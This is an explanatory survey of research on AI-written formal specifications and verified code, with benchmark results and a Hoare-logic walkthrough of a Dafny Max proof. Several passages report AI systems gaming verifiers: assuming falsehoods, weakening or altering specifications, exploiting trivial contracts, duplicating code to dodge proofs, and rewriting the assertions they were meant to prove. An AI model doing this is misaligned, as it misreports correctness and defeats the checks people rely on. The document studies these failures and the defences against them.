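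*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) reports the habit forming without any change to the model's weights. The system translates Dafny programs into Verus and reuses its successes as examples for later rounds. Before reuse, a filter removes suspect translations. It uses fixed rules to catch known ways of bypassing the verifier, a model to compare each translation with its original, and another model to try to satisfy each new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the filter in a trial on 100 programs, the model produced one translation that passed only because it told the verifier to assume something false, and the model soon used the same trick in every program. After they blocked that trick, others appeared, including trivial specifications.

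In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny code. When they rewarded only valid syntax and successful verification, the verification rate rose but the specifications kept getting worse, because the model left out clauses that it couldn't get verified. They then added a reward for contracts that the verifier could prove at least as strong as a reference contract. This stopped the decline but slightly lowered the verification rate. However, the added reward only requires a contract to be as strong as the reference, and a language model wrote the references.

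*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) replaces the reference contract with tests. It runs the program on chosen inputs, changes the outputs, and rewards a verified contract according to the share of changed outputs it rejects. In one example, a method looks for a named item in a list. The reference contract guarantees only that the item is there if the method returns true, so a method that always returns false satisfies it. The reference contract rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs, a contract from a model trained to match references rejected 5, and one from SpecRL rejected all 8.

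Training needs an explicit penalty for trivial contracts because they can otherwise score higher than serious attempts. In SpecRL, a contract receives 0.20 for compiling, another 0.30 for verifying, and up to 0.50 more for rejecting wrong outputs. Without a penalty, a contract that guarantees nothing would receive 0.50, while a serious attempt that fails verification receives 0.20. Huang and colleagues give zero to openly trivial contracts and whenever the model alters the code. In an experiment with a small model, removing the reward for rejecting wrong outputs lowered the share rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the verification reward instead raised that share to 29.4%, but fewer contracts verified than before reinforcement learning.

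SpecRL also provides evidence of pressure in the other direction. Its largest model verified nearly twice as many multi-method programs after reinforcement learning as before. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger contracts, since a weak contract on one method can make the methods that call it impossible to verify. However, their tests measure how well a specification fits the code, which they acknowledge isn't the same as fitting the intent. For the faulty `Max`, the tests would treat 0 as the correct result for [−5,−3,−7] and could treat −3, the actual maximum, as wrong.

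Preventing the model from editing the contract doesn't help if the contract is already weak. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) gave a model no reward if it changed the contract of a Dafny task. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, out of a maximum of 1. Tan read the logged outputs for five tasks and found programs that met the contract without solving the problem. One contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. Another task included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. That program would serve a user well, but it teaches the model nothing about writing algorithms. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from weak contracts.

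Tan next had a language model score a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149. In a new training run on these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The tasks came from more varied sources and the filter had removed the easiest, so exploitation alone doesn't explain the lower figures. Training with up to four attempts per task and verifier feedback later raised the pass rate on the filtered set from 9.7% to 31.1%.

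Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, designed a reward that scores cheating lower than failing. A complete proof of the original specification scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only after a change to the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less. Their check requires the returned specification to match the original exactly, so it also catches added preconditions. They count the proof obligations before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by creating easy ones.

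With this reward, their largest model's success rate at writing verified code for one benchmark rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a simpler reward of 1 for a sound proof and 0 for anything else, it reached 71.0%. Both rewards ruled out cheating, so the difference shows the value of partial credit, not of the integrity check.

### Failed proofs also expose bad specifications

De Moura's point that proof attempts expose wrong assumptions counts against this pessimism, and *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) supports it. Models wrote Lean specifications for 3,037 programming problems, each with a readable postcondition and a version that Lean can run on test cases. Attempts to prove the two versions equivalent exposed errors in 31 problems, all of which had passed the tests and a review by language models. Nineteen of the errors were in the readable version, which the tests never run.

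Such a proof cannot reveal a misunderstanding that both versions share. An expert reviewed 300 of the problems and found errors in 21, including 9 where the two postconditions agreed with each other but not with the problem. Proving the programs correct exposed one more error.

AuXSpec also removes the second cause of drift by having the model write the specification from the problem description before any code exists. The system freezes each part it accepts, and repairs may change only the faulty part. In training, a specification that merely restates an algorithm earns a reward of 0.1, less than a specification that fails its tests. The larger model's first-attempt success rate rose from 4.5% to 65.7% after training. Experts examined 100 of the trained models' accepted specifications and confirmed 90, and the errors in the rest were all in the definition of a valid input. Writing the specification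 first prevents the model from copying the code, but the model can still misread the request.

In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, a post for the company Tweag, Spiwack (2026) describes how failed proofs both helped and harmed a small project. Spiwack wrote specifications for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true, and had a coding agent write almost all the code and all the proofs in Rocq. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and he left parts of it out. When the agent couldn't prove something, it produced counterexamples that helped him see what he had got wrong. But it also altered his specifications, assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove, and made a function's algorithm worse when that made a proof easier. Once it duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a rewrite was correct.

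After a failure, Spiwack could compare the counterexample with what he wanted and correct the invariant. In an unattended loop, the model decides what to change, and its goal is acceptance by the verifier. This may partly explain why Wang, Chen and colleagues saw faithfulness fall after the first round of repair.

Spiwack found using the agent much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but he thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program himself without a proof. He is not convinced that generating code from tight specifications is a good way to program, because the specifications are hard to write and leave out the algorithm, so somebody still has to read the code. He notes that this was one person's experience with one small program. He recommends keeping the important statements visibly separate from their proofs so that any change to a statement stands out.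 He hadn't done so in his own project, where one proof file grew to more than 7,000 lines.

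## How often do machine-written specifications miss the requirement?

In their October 2026 study of faulty programs, Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's specification makes verification fail when it should. They took 500 problems from online programming contests and 1,403 short human-written solutions in C, of which 500 were correct and 903 wrong. Each wrong program runs normally but gives a wrong answer on some input. The model received the problem statement and one program, with no hint about whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification in ACSL, a notation for contracts in C. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

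Because a proof can fail even when the specification isn't faithful, Wang and colleagues also turned each specification into run-time checks that stop the program when it breaks a condition. They ran the faulty program with these checks on up to 40 tests, favouring tests on which it gives a wrong answer, and assigned labels as follows:

| Label | Frama-C | Runs with a wrong answer | Runs with a right answer |
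|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rejects | Checks stop more than 40% | No condition |
| Wrong | Rejects | Checks stop 40% or fewer | No condition |
| Weak | Accepts | Checks stop 40% or fewer | Checks stop 10% or fewer |
| Misled | Accepts | Checks stop more than 40%, or | Checks stop more than 10% |

A fifth label, *other*, covers specifications for which too many tests timed out or would not run.

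A specification can be labeled "correct" even if it accepts more than half of the wrong answers. Rejecting right answers doesn't count against it either, so a specification that forbids every output would be labeled "correct".

The distinction between weak and misled specifications is also unreliable. A verified program can't break its own postcondition on a permitted input. If a check stops it anyway, the input was probably one the precondition excludes, or the machine's arithmetic differed from the proof's. A contract that copied the faulty behaviour exactly would never stop the program, so it would count as weak under these rules. Human judgement is better evidence. Reviewers read 150 specifications, 50 from each of three models, and called 48 misled and 27 weak. Their agreement with the automatic labels was moderate, with a kappa between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect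 agreement.

### A quarter of the wrong programs

Here are the results for the 903 wrong programs:

| Model | Invalid syntax | Correct | Wrong | Misled | Weak | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 176 | 235 | 156 | 27 | 6 | 303 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 390 | 219 | 109 | 36 | 33 | 116 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 413 | 222 | 103 | 48 | 35 | 82 |

With every model, only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification labelled correct. GPT-5.5 made far fewer syntax errors than the other models, but its share of faithful specifications was only slightly higher. That share is uncertain because GPT-5.5 tends to write complicated specifications with auxiliary definitions and axioms, and the run-time checks could not classify 303 of them. If all 303 were faithful, the share would rise from 26% to 60%.

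Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models. Together these two columns contain every wrong program that Frama-C accepted: 33 for GPT-5.5, 69 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 83 for GPT-5.4-mini. These totals are small next to 903 in large part because Frama-C often failed to complete proofs. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, it accepted 29 of the 72 wrong programs that have no branches or loops, but only 4 of the 307 with nested loops. It could prove almost nothing about nested loops with those specifications, and verified none of the 172 correct programs that contain them.

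When Frama-C checked programs against specifications written by GPT-5.4-mini, it accepted 73 correct programs and 83 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted programs were wrong. With GPT-5.5's specifications, it accepted 126 correct programs and 33 wrong ones, so about one in five was wrong. Nearly two-thirds of the programs in the benchmark are wrong, and these error rates would be lower for a collection with fewer wrong programs.

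Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, which probably lowered the scores. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a related C task with and without reasoning, and reasoning helped all five. On the older half of the programs, it raised the first-attempt success rate of the smallest model, Qwen3-32B, from 6% to 27%. Nobody has yet repeated the test on wrong programs with reasoning on.

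Repeated repair helped two models but not a third. In the most elaborate workflow, the model first worked out the contract from the requirement alone, then wrote the full specification and revised it for up to three rounds. A second model decided when to stop, and could do so even if verification had failed. With the repair rounds, the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 24.6% to 32.2% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 24.3% to 28.5% for DeepSeek-v4-pro, but fell from 28.3% to 27.8% for GPT-5.5.

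The same study shows why the verifier's acceptance rate is a poor basis for choosing a method. On the 500 correct programs, 22.7% of specifications verified when the models were given only the code, 18.5% when they were given the code and the requirement, and 9.3% when they were given the requirement and the function's signature. One problem describes a growing diamond of cells, in which each size consists of the previous one plus every cell that shares a side with it. The program returns 2n(n−1)+1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. Given the requirement as well, it wrote a recursive definition that followed the wording. This second specification is closer to the requirement, but it counts as a failure because proving that the definition agrees with the formula takes induction, which the solvers could not do.

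Wang and colleagues also compared their method with HoarePrompt, which never produces a formal specification. HoarePrompt has a model describe the program's state in ordinary language, step by step, and then judge whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, it recognised 87.5% of the correct programs and wrongly passed 6.4% of the wrong ones. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on correct and wrong programs, was 0.91. The published balanced accuracy for formal specifications from GPT-5.5 with the basic prompt is 0.26, while random guessing would score 0.5.

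That second figure is misleading. It counts every wrong program without a faithful specification as passed, although Frama-C rejected most of them. The rates also match the full set of 1,403 programs, while HoarePrompt ran on 557. If "passed" means that Frama-C accepted the program, then 25% of the correct programs and 4% of the wrong ones passed with GPT-5.5's specifications, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.61. HoarePrompt is still clearly better at sorting these programs, because most correct programs were never proved. However, it used more than four times as many tokens, and its verdicts come from a model without a proof.

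### Accepted, tied to a specification, or faithful

Verification can also succeed because there was hardly anything to prove. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, November 2026) separately measures three things that a single "verified" figure usually combines: whether the verifier accepts the code, whether the proof is tied to a named specification, and whether that specification captures the requirement.

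For the second measurement they use a quick check on the text of the contract. Suppose a Dafny method has the postconditions E₁, …, Eₙ, and a separate file S contains the specification. Preds(S) is the set of predicates and functions that S defines, and Ids(Eᵢ) is the set of names that appear in Eᵢ. The method passes if

> n ≥ 1 and, for some i and some p in Preds(S), p is in Ids(Eᵢ).

The method must have at least one postcondition that refers to something from the specification file. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds and does no proving.

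Vempaty and colleagues applied it to a pipeline that other researchers published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7, ten times per problem, on three collections of Python problems. The last two columns are percentages of the accepted samples:

| Collection | Accepted by Dafny | Has any postcondition | Tied to the specification |
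|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

Dafny verified almost everything on HumanEval, but nearly 95% of the accepted samples had no postcondition, so it proved almost nothing about what those programs return.

Much of the gap comes from the prompt. The pipeline's worked example is a method with no postcondition, followed by a main program whose `expect` statements compare the result with known answers. Dafny assumes these statements during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model copied the example's form and had no instruction to write a postcondition. The share of tied samples hardly changed between easy and hard problems, which also suggests that the format limited that share, although Vempaty and colleagues did not test a different prompt. The code itself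 was usually fine, with 92.6% of the HumanEval samples passing the standard tests. The 1.9% describes this pipeline's output and is very weak evidence of how well Claude can write specifications.

A missing reference doesn't prove that a contract is vacuous either. The full contract for `Max` would fail the check because its postconditions mention no predicate from another file. The one-line version, `ensures IsMax(s, m)`, would pass even with the empty definition of `IsMax`. On HumanEval, 3.4% of the accepted samples had postconditions without a reference, and the check can't show which of those are vacuous.

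For the third measurement, Vempaty and colleagues tested their own pipeline, which rejects anything that fails the check. It writes the specification, code and proof in Dafny and translates the result into Rust. They counted a sample as fully verified only if every component had a proof, then ran it on tests that the pipeline had not seen. Of 1,080 fully verified samples for a Rust version of the MBPP collection, 124 failed, or 11.48%. They also used part of VeriContest, a set of Rust contest problems. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 writes correct code for 92% of VeriContest problems but finds a proof for only 14%. Of the pipeline's 1,545 fully verified samples for VeriContest, 229 failed, or 14.82%.

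A weak specification is an obvious possible cause of these failures, but there are others. The translation from Dafny to Rust may contain a mistake, or the code that connects the program to the tests may convert a value wrongly. Components that are correct separately may not work together, and the expected answer in a test may be wrong. A program may also be correct but too slow, like many of AxDafny's verified solutions. Vempaty and colleagues don't rank the possible causes, so 11% and 15% are rates of failed programs, not of bad specifications.

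The tests also miss bad specifications whenever the code is right. On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 fully verified samples passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also passed the benchmark's own checks, which compare the precondition with a reference and use a tool called Post2Exe to run the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. The code in the other 781 samples (59%) gave the right answers, but its contract or another part of the result failed a check.

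### Comparison with a reference specification

Other researchers judge a specification by comparing it with an expert's. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) does this for 189 programming tasks in Lean. The two preconditions must allow the same inputs, and the two postconditions must allow the same outputs on every valid input. A model first tries to prove that they do. If it can't, the evaluator uses test cases, typically about 5 valid and 12 invalid ones for each task.

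One of their tasks is to remove the element at position k from a list. Positions start at 0, so the reference specification requires k < length. For a list of five elements, the precondition k < length - 1 wrongly excludes k = 4, which is a valid position, while k < length + 1 wrongly admits k = 5, where there is nothing to remove. The evaluator detects each mistake with a single test.

The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, wrote a specification that passed in 52.3% of tasks on its first attempt. It wrote correct code in 72.6% and a successful proof in 4.9%. Ye and colleagues use error bars to show the few specifications for which the evaluation was inconclusive. These results are now mainly of historical interest because o3 is several generations old.

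*Beyond Type-checking* reports results for a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 189 tasks, but they do not give a usable rate. The model ran in four configurations with different prompts and output formats, which produced 756 results: 185 passed the tests, 469 did not, and 102 had no measurement. Of the 469, 357 carried an error from the testing software, and the other 112 lacked enough evidence to show that the specification was at fault. One configuration passed 95 of the 189 tasks. Another produced 173 valid Lean specifications but passed no tasks, because the evaluator lost parts of the contract when it converted the specifications.

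In one task from that run, the requirement was to remove duplicates from a list of integers and sort the result. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification said that the output has no duplicates, is in increasing order, and contains the same numbers as the input. This specification was correct, but it scored 0 out of 5 on valid outputs and 0 out of 15 on invalid ones because Lean had no automatic way to check whether a given output satisfied it.

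Scores can also be too high. To test their measures, the same researchers wrote a contract by hand. Its postcondition accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded every input that the task required. It scored 100% on both tests of the postcondition, even though any program would satisfy the contract. The researchers did not measure how often models make this mistake.

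A reference specification may be wrong. One task in CLEVER, the Lean benchmark that Sosso and colleagues audited, is to find the area of a triangle with base a and height h. Because of a misplaced implication, the reference constrains the result only when a is 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts 999 as the area. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification correctly required ah/2 for non-negative inputs, but a perfect comparison would have counted it as a miss because it differs from the reference.

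*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also from October, is the largest of these comparisons. It collected 13,716 results from five models and four workflows on 762 Rust tasks, each with a working program and a reference contract. Verus accepted 7,081 results that could be scored. Three checks then looked for an always-false precondition or always-true postcondition, test cases that the contract gets wrong, and differences from the reference contract.

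Only 42.3% of the accepted results passed all three. Many of the remaining 57.7% failed only because Verus could not prove that they matched the reference, which does not show that they are faulty. About 24% of the accepted results had stronger evidence against them, usually a specific input and output that the contract gets wrong. One contract for finding the shortest list in a collection required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection, so for the lists [1,2] and [3] it allows [9].

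*VerusEval* compares postconditions on all inputs, including those that the preconditions exclude. It is stricter than VERINA in this respect, which inflates the higher figure. For example, two contracts for `Max` that both require a non-empty list would count as different if their postconditions differed only for an empty one, although no valid call could reveal the difference. The references were a problem here too. The researchers picked out 61 suspicious ones and judged 36 of them probably defective. When they corrected one, 10 of the 11 results that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version.

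Results that Verus accepted were provably equivalent to the reference more often (46.8%) than those whose proof failed (14.5%). But acceptance rates were no guide to which model wrote better contracts. On the tasks where both could be scored, DeepSeek-Reasoner's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher than Llama 4 Maverick's, but it had no clear lead in equivalence. All five models in the study are now old, so the comparison between acceptance and equivalence is more useful than the rates themselves.

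### Scores that partly measure something else

Testing a specification on concrete cases avoids the need for a reference, but a proof assistant still requires a proof that the specification accepts each case. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, the August 2026 study of specification strength, six models wrote Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that each specification accepts the correct output on every test, an average of 756 per problem. A specification also had to reject ten wrong outputs.

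The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 46 of the 164 problems (28.05%), and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded on two. The researchers also wrote and carefully reviewed their own specifications for all 164 problems, and only 50 of those (30.49%) passed all the tests of correct outputs. The best model therefore nearly matched the experts, and its low score mostly reflects how hard the proofs are.

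Syntax errors account for another part of the shortfall. Rocq accepted 128 of Gemini's 164 specifications, and 100 of them passed the first test. The final drop, from 100 to 46, could be because some specifications are wrong on unusual inputs or because Gemini failed to find some proofs. No specification that passed all the correct outputs failed on the wrong ones, but that check was lenient because Gemini tried to prove that a specification accepts a wrong output only if it first judged that it does.

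In *LiveFMBench*, a study from May 2026, Xu and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models 630 C programs, each containing an assertion that should hold at some point in the program, but no requirement in ordinary language. The models had to add the contracts and loop invariants that Frama-C needed to prove the assertion, and return the whole file. To reduce the risk that the models had seen the answers in training, the researchers took 360 of the programs from a 2025 competition. Reasoning models' first-attempt success averaged 10% on these programs, compared with 31% on the older ones, but the newer programs are also more complex.

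A result is unfaithful here if the model changed the program or the assertion. Depending on the model and the programs, 9% to 73% of outputs were unfaithful. When Xu and colleagues excluded these, the number of successful first attempts fell by 18% to 35% on average, and they put the overall effect at roughly 20%. This is a relative drop, so a model that seemed to solve 38% of the older programs actually solved about 31%.

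Many of the changes were harmless. One model replaced a global variable with a macro, which had no effect on the result. Another had to prove that every element of an array is 0, but replaced this with the assertion that element i is 1 if i, shifted right by 16 bits, exceeds 250, and 0 otherwise. The array has fewer than 100,000 elements, so the shifted value never exceeds 1 and the new assertion is equivalent to the original. Xu and colleagues are right to reject such edits, because a model should not rewrite the claim it has to prove. But their figure measures only tampering, so it would not include a weak contract for a helper function if Frama-C could still prove the original assertion.

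### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

| Source | What counts as a miss | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (C) | No specification labelled correct | All wrong programs | 74–76% |
| Vempaty and colleagues (Python) | No reference to the specification file | Samples that Dafny accepted | 97–98% |
| Vempaty and colleagues (Rust) | The program fails a hidden test | Fully verified samples | 11–15% |
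| Ye and colleagues (Lean, o3) | No match with the reference | All tasks | 48% |
| *VerusEval* (Rust) | Not cleared by all three checks | Results that Verus accepted | 58% |
| *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Rocq) | Bad syntax, a test without a proof, or a wrong output accepted | All tasks | 72–99% |
| Xu and colleagues (C) | The model changed the program or the assertion | Successful first attempts | 18–35% |

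Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they measure different things. Syntax errors count as misses in some rows and are excluded from others. They are a nuisance but not dangerous, since nobody trusts a specification that doesn't compile. Contracts that are too strong count as misses in the comparisons with a reference, and in practice they usually show up as failed proofs. The dangerous case is a valid proof of a contract that is too weak, and no row reports that case separately.

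The choice of denominator alone can move the result from one end of the scale to the other. GPT-5.5's specifications for the 903 wrong programs give all of these:

| Question | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many wrong programs lack a specification labelled correct? | 668 of 903 | 74% |
| How many valid specifications lack that label? | 492 of 727 | 68% |
| How many of those with a definite label are not correct? | 189 of 424 | 45% |
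| How many accepted programs, from the whole benchmark, are wrong? | 33 of 159 | 21% |
| How many wrong programs did Frama-C accept? | 33 of 903 | 4% |

Each is a fair answer to a different question. The first is relevant to someone who wants a machine to write specifications without help. The fourth is closest to what a user needs to know when told that a program has passed, but it depends heavily on how many of the programs were wrong to begin with.

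The possible mistakes also depend on the test material. If the program is correct, as in *VerusEval*, copying its behaviour into the contract gives a good contract, and a misled specification can't arise. Wang and colleagues could find misled specifications only because they supplied faulty programs. Every contest problem comes with a precise statement, and the studies provide little evidence about vague requests or large systems. Benchmarks that test how well a model judges specifications, such as *claimcheck* (2026), which has 3,234 labelled examples, don't fill this gap either, because researchers planted their faults, so the number of faults reflects the benchmark's design.

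Two comparisons are more reliable than any of the rates because each uses a single set of outputs. In *VerusEval*, about 24% of the accepted contracts had strong evidence against them and 58% could not be cleared, so the true share of faulty contracts probably lies between those figures for those models and tasks. On the VeriContest problems, hidden tests found faults in 15% of the fully verified samples, while only 535 of the 1,545 (35%) went through the stricter checks without an objection.

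## How do contracts and Hoare logic reduce what a person must read?

Machine-written contracts are wrong often enough that somebody has to read them. Hoare logic limits how much that person must read by separating the claim about a program from its proof, so the person can read the claim and leave the proof to a machine.

Bertrand Meyer, who created the programming language Eiffel, built a method of programming on this separation and called it *design by contract*. He explains in Artima's *Design by Contract*, an interview, that one routine acts as client and another as supplier, and that the contract states what each owes the other. *ET*, a tutorial for Eiffel, uses the example of a telephone company, which owes nothing to a customer who hasn't paid the bill. For `Max`, the terms are:

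| | Must | Can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Pass a list with at least one element | Getting the largest element back |
| `Max` | Return the largest element | Never receiving an empty list |

This works only if the contract states every requirement. For example, whoever wrote `Max` can't add afterwards that the list should also have been sorted.

### Hoare's rules

Hoare gave a rule for each way of building up a program. For an assignment, which gives the variable x the value of an expression f, the rule is:

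> {P with f in place of x} x := f {P}

The rule for an assignment x := f works backwards from the postcondition, because anything that must be true of x afterwards must already be true of f. For example, i ≤ 10 holds after i := i + 1 only if i + 1 ≤ 10 holds before it.

Two pieces of code in sequence need a condition R that links them:

> If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q}, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}.

A loop repeats its body C for as long as a test B is true:

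> If {P and B} C {P}, then {P} while B do C {P and not B}.

Here P is the loop invariant. If one pass preserves it, any number of passes will, so the proof doesn't depend on how many there are. Textbooks add a rule for `if`, which requires a proof of the same postcondition on each branch. These rules don't cover termination, which Dafny proves separately by finding a quantity that shrinks on every pass but can't shrink forever.

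### A proof of `Max`

This version of `Max` starts from the first element and scans the rest:

```dafny
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x <= m
{
  m := s[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |s|
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && s[k] == m
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] <= m
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
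    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The variable i counts the elements scanned so far. The invariants state that i stays within the list, that m occurs in the scanned part, and that nothing in the scanned part exceeds m. On [5,3,7] the values are:

| Moment | i | Scanned part | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| On entry to the loop | 1 | [5] | 5 |
| After one pass | 2 | [5,3] | 5 |
| After two passes | 3 | [5,3,7] | 7 |

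The proof has to cover every list. On entry, m is s[0] and i is 1. By the assignment rule, the invariants hold there if 1 ≤ |s|, if s[0] is in the one-element list [s[0]], and if nothing in that list exceeds s[0]. The precondition guarantees the first condition, and the other two hold because s[0] is the only element of [s[0]].

Now suppose the invariants hold and i < |s|, so s[i] has not been scanned yet. If s[i] is greater than m, the code sets m to s[i]. The new m is in the scanned part, which now includes s[i], and it is larger than the old m, which was at least as large as every earlier element. If s[i] is not greater than m, the code leaves m unchanged, and m is still at least as large as every scanned element. In both cases the invariants hold with i + 1 in place of i, so they hold after the assignment i := i + 1.

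When the loop ends, i < |s| is false. The invariants include i ≤ |s|, so i must equal |s|. The scanned part is then the whole list, and the other two invariants become the contract's two guarantees. Koenig and Leino show in a similar loop that, without the upper bound on i, Dafny can prove only that i has reached or passed the limit. The faulty loop that skips the last element fails at this step because the scanned part may still be one element short when the loop stops.

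### What an auditor reads

The file has 16 lines:

| Part | Lines | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, precondition and guarantees | 4 | A person |
| Loop invariants | 3 | Dafny |
| Statements | 5 | Dafny |
| Lines with only a brace | 4 | Dafny |

An auditor who wants to know what `Max` returns need only read the first four lines. The invariants can't mislead anyone about the result, because Dafny rejects false ones and can't finish the proof if they are too weak. Different invariants could prove the same theorem. Hoare's proof for his division program has 12 lines, which he called excessively tedious, but only the last line states the theorem. A reader can skip far more in the very long proofs that models now write.

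Four lines are enough only because this contract uses only built-in notions. With `ensures IsMax(s, m)`, the auditor must also read the definition of `IsMax` and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly. This can cancel most of the reduction in reading, as in the Galois experiment, where most of the Lean code was definitions.

The auditor must also look for a clause stating what the procedure may change. `Max` has no `modifies` clause, so Dafny does not let it alter any array or object that existed before the call. A version that sorted an array in place would need `modifies a`, and its contract would have to relate the new contents to the old. When several parts of a program share memory, such clauses become harder to write and read.

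A person can skip lemmas that Dafny has proved, but needs to read any marked `{:axiom}` and any `assume` statements along with the contract. A text search finds both. The person also needs to read the body to check anything the contract leaves out, such as running time.

### Callers see only the contract

Hoare expected the proof of a large program to follow the program's structure. Once proved, a subroutine's assertions can serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls the subroutine, and a programmer may replace the subroutine with any other that meets the same assertions. But if the assertions are weak, the replacement may be useless.

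Koenig and Leino explain that Dafny "forgets" the body of every method except the one it is checking. In their example, a method `Abs` computes absolute values correctly, but its contract guarantees only that the result isn't negative. A caller that asserts `Abs(3)` is 3 fails verification, although the assertion is true, because a method that always returned 0 would also meet the contract.

Here are two callers of a `Max` that has lost the guarantee `m in s`:

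```dafny
method WinningBid(bids: seq<int>) returns (w: int)
  requires |bids| > 0
  ensures w in bids
{
  w := Max(bids);   // rejected
}

method ShelfHeight(books: seq<int>) returns (h: int)
  requires |books| > 0
  ensures forall b :: b in books ==> b <= h
{
  h := Max(books);  // accepted
}
```

`WinningBid` must return a bid that somebody made. The weakened contract doesn't guarantee one, so Dafny rejects `WinningBid` even if the body of `Max` is correct. `ShelfHeight` needs only a height that no book exceeds, so it verifies. It would still verify if `Max` returned the maximum plus one, which would make the shelf slightly too tall, and no error would point to the missing clause.

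A caller that fails to verify is a useful warning, but the error appears in `WinningBid`, not in `Max`. A model repairing the file might delete `ensures w in bids`, which leaves the same gap in `WinningBid`'s contract. If this happens at every level, the gap reaches the outermost contract.

The same modularity lets an auditor skip most of the contracts in a large program. The guarantee of `ShelfHeight` holds for every `Max` that meets the weak contract, so the weakness of that contract can't make the guarantee false. If unverified code also calls `Max`, perhaps to print the height of the tallest book, the auditor must also read the contract of `Max`.

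### Ways to keep contracts readable

Lahiri distinguishes executable contracts from those that only a verifier can handle, such as ones that quantify over infinitely many values. An executable contract is easier to read because the reader can try it out. Both guarantees of `Max` range over a finite list, so a computer can evaluate them. For the list [5,3,7], 7 satisfies both guarantees, but 5 and 8 do not.

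**Reference implementations.** Koenig and Leino give an example of de Moura's shortcut, in which a slow but obviously correct program serves as the specification. Their function `fib` follows the textbook definition, in which each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two. Computing `fib(40)` this way takes more than 300 million calls. Their fast method needs 39 passes through a loop, and its only guarantee is that the result equals `fib(n)`. An auditor can read the definition and ignore the loop and its invariants.

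A reference function works well when the requirement already describes how to compute the result. It works less well for `Max`, because a recursive function for the maximum is longer than the two guarantees and easier to get wrong. It also fixes one answer for each input, so it is too strong when the requirement allows several.

Procedures that work on the same data structure often repeat the same conditions. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe et al., 2025) gives an example from Z3, the solver behind Dafny. A method that inserts into a linked list checks the same property four times, before and after the insertion for each of the two nodes involved. A **class invariant** states such a property once, and every public method must preserve it. For an AVL tree, a self-balancing search tree, three properties are enough: values are in order, the heights of the two sides of each node differ by at most one,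 and the recorded heights are correct.

ClassInvGen has GPT-4o propose invariants as C++ functions, along with test inputs. It runs each invariant before and after every public method, tries to repair any that fail, and discards them after repeated failures. On nine data structures, 77% of the model's invariants passed separate unit tests without this filter, and all passed with it. Sun and colleagues had first corrected the bugs in those data structures. Faulty code could violate an invariant that matched the intent, and the filter could then discard that invariant.

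In the case study on Z3, a person still had to sort the useful invariants from the rest. The tool produced 56 invariants for a class of 1,635 lines. One of Z3's main authors judged 11 distinct ones correct and useful, including the two that the developers had already written. Another 5 were correct but of limited use, 16 were correct but useless, 2 were wrong, and the rest were repetitions.

Lahiri writes that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. That claim seems too strong for functional correctness. An `insert` method that discards the new value leaves an AVL tree ordered and balanced, so the tree still satisfies all three properties. In the C++ experiment, the invariants caught 118 of the 1,057 deliberately altered programs that the unit tests had missed. Class invariants shorten method contracts by stating the shared conditions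 once, but someone must still read what each method is supposed to do.

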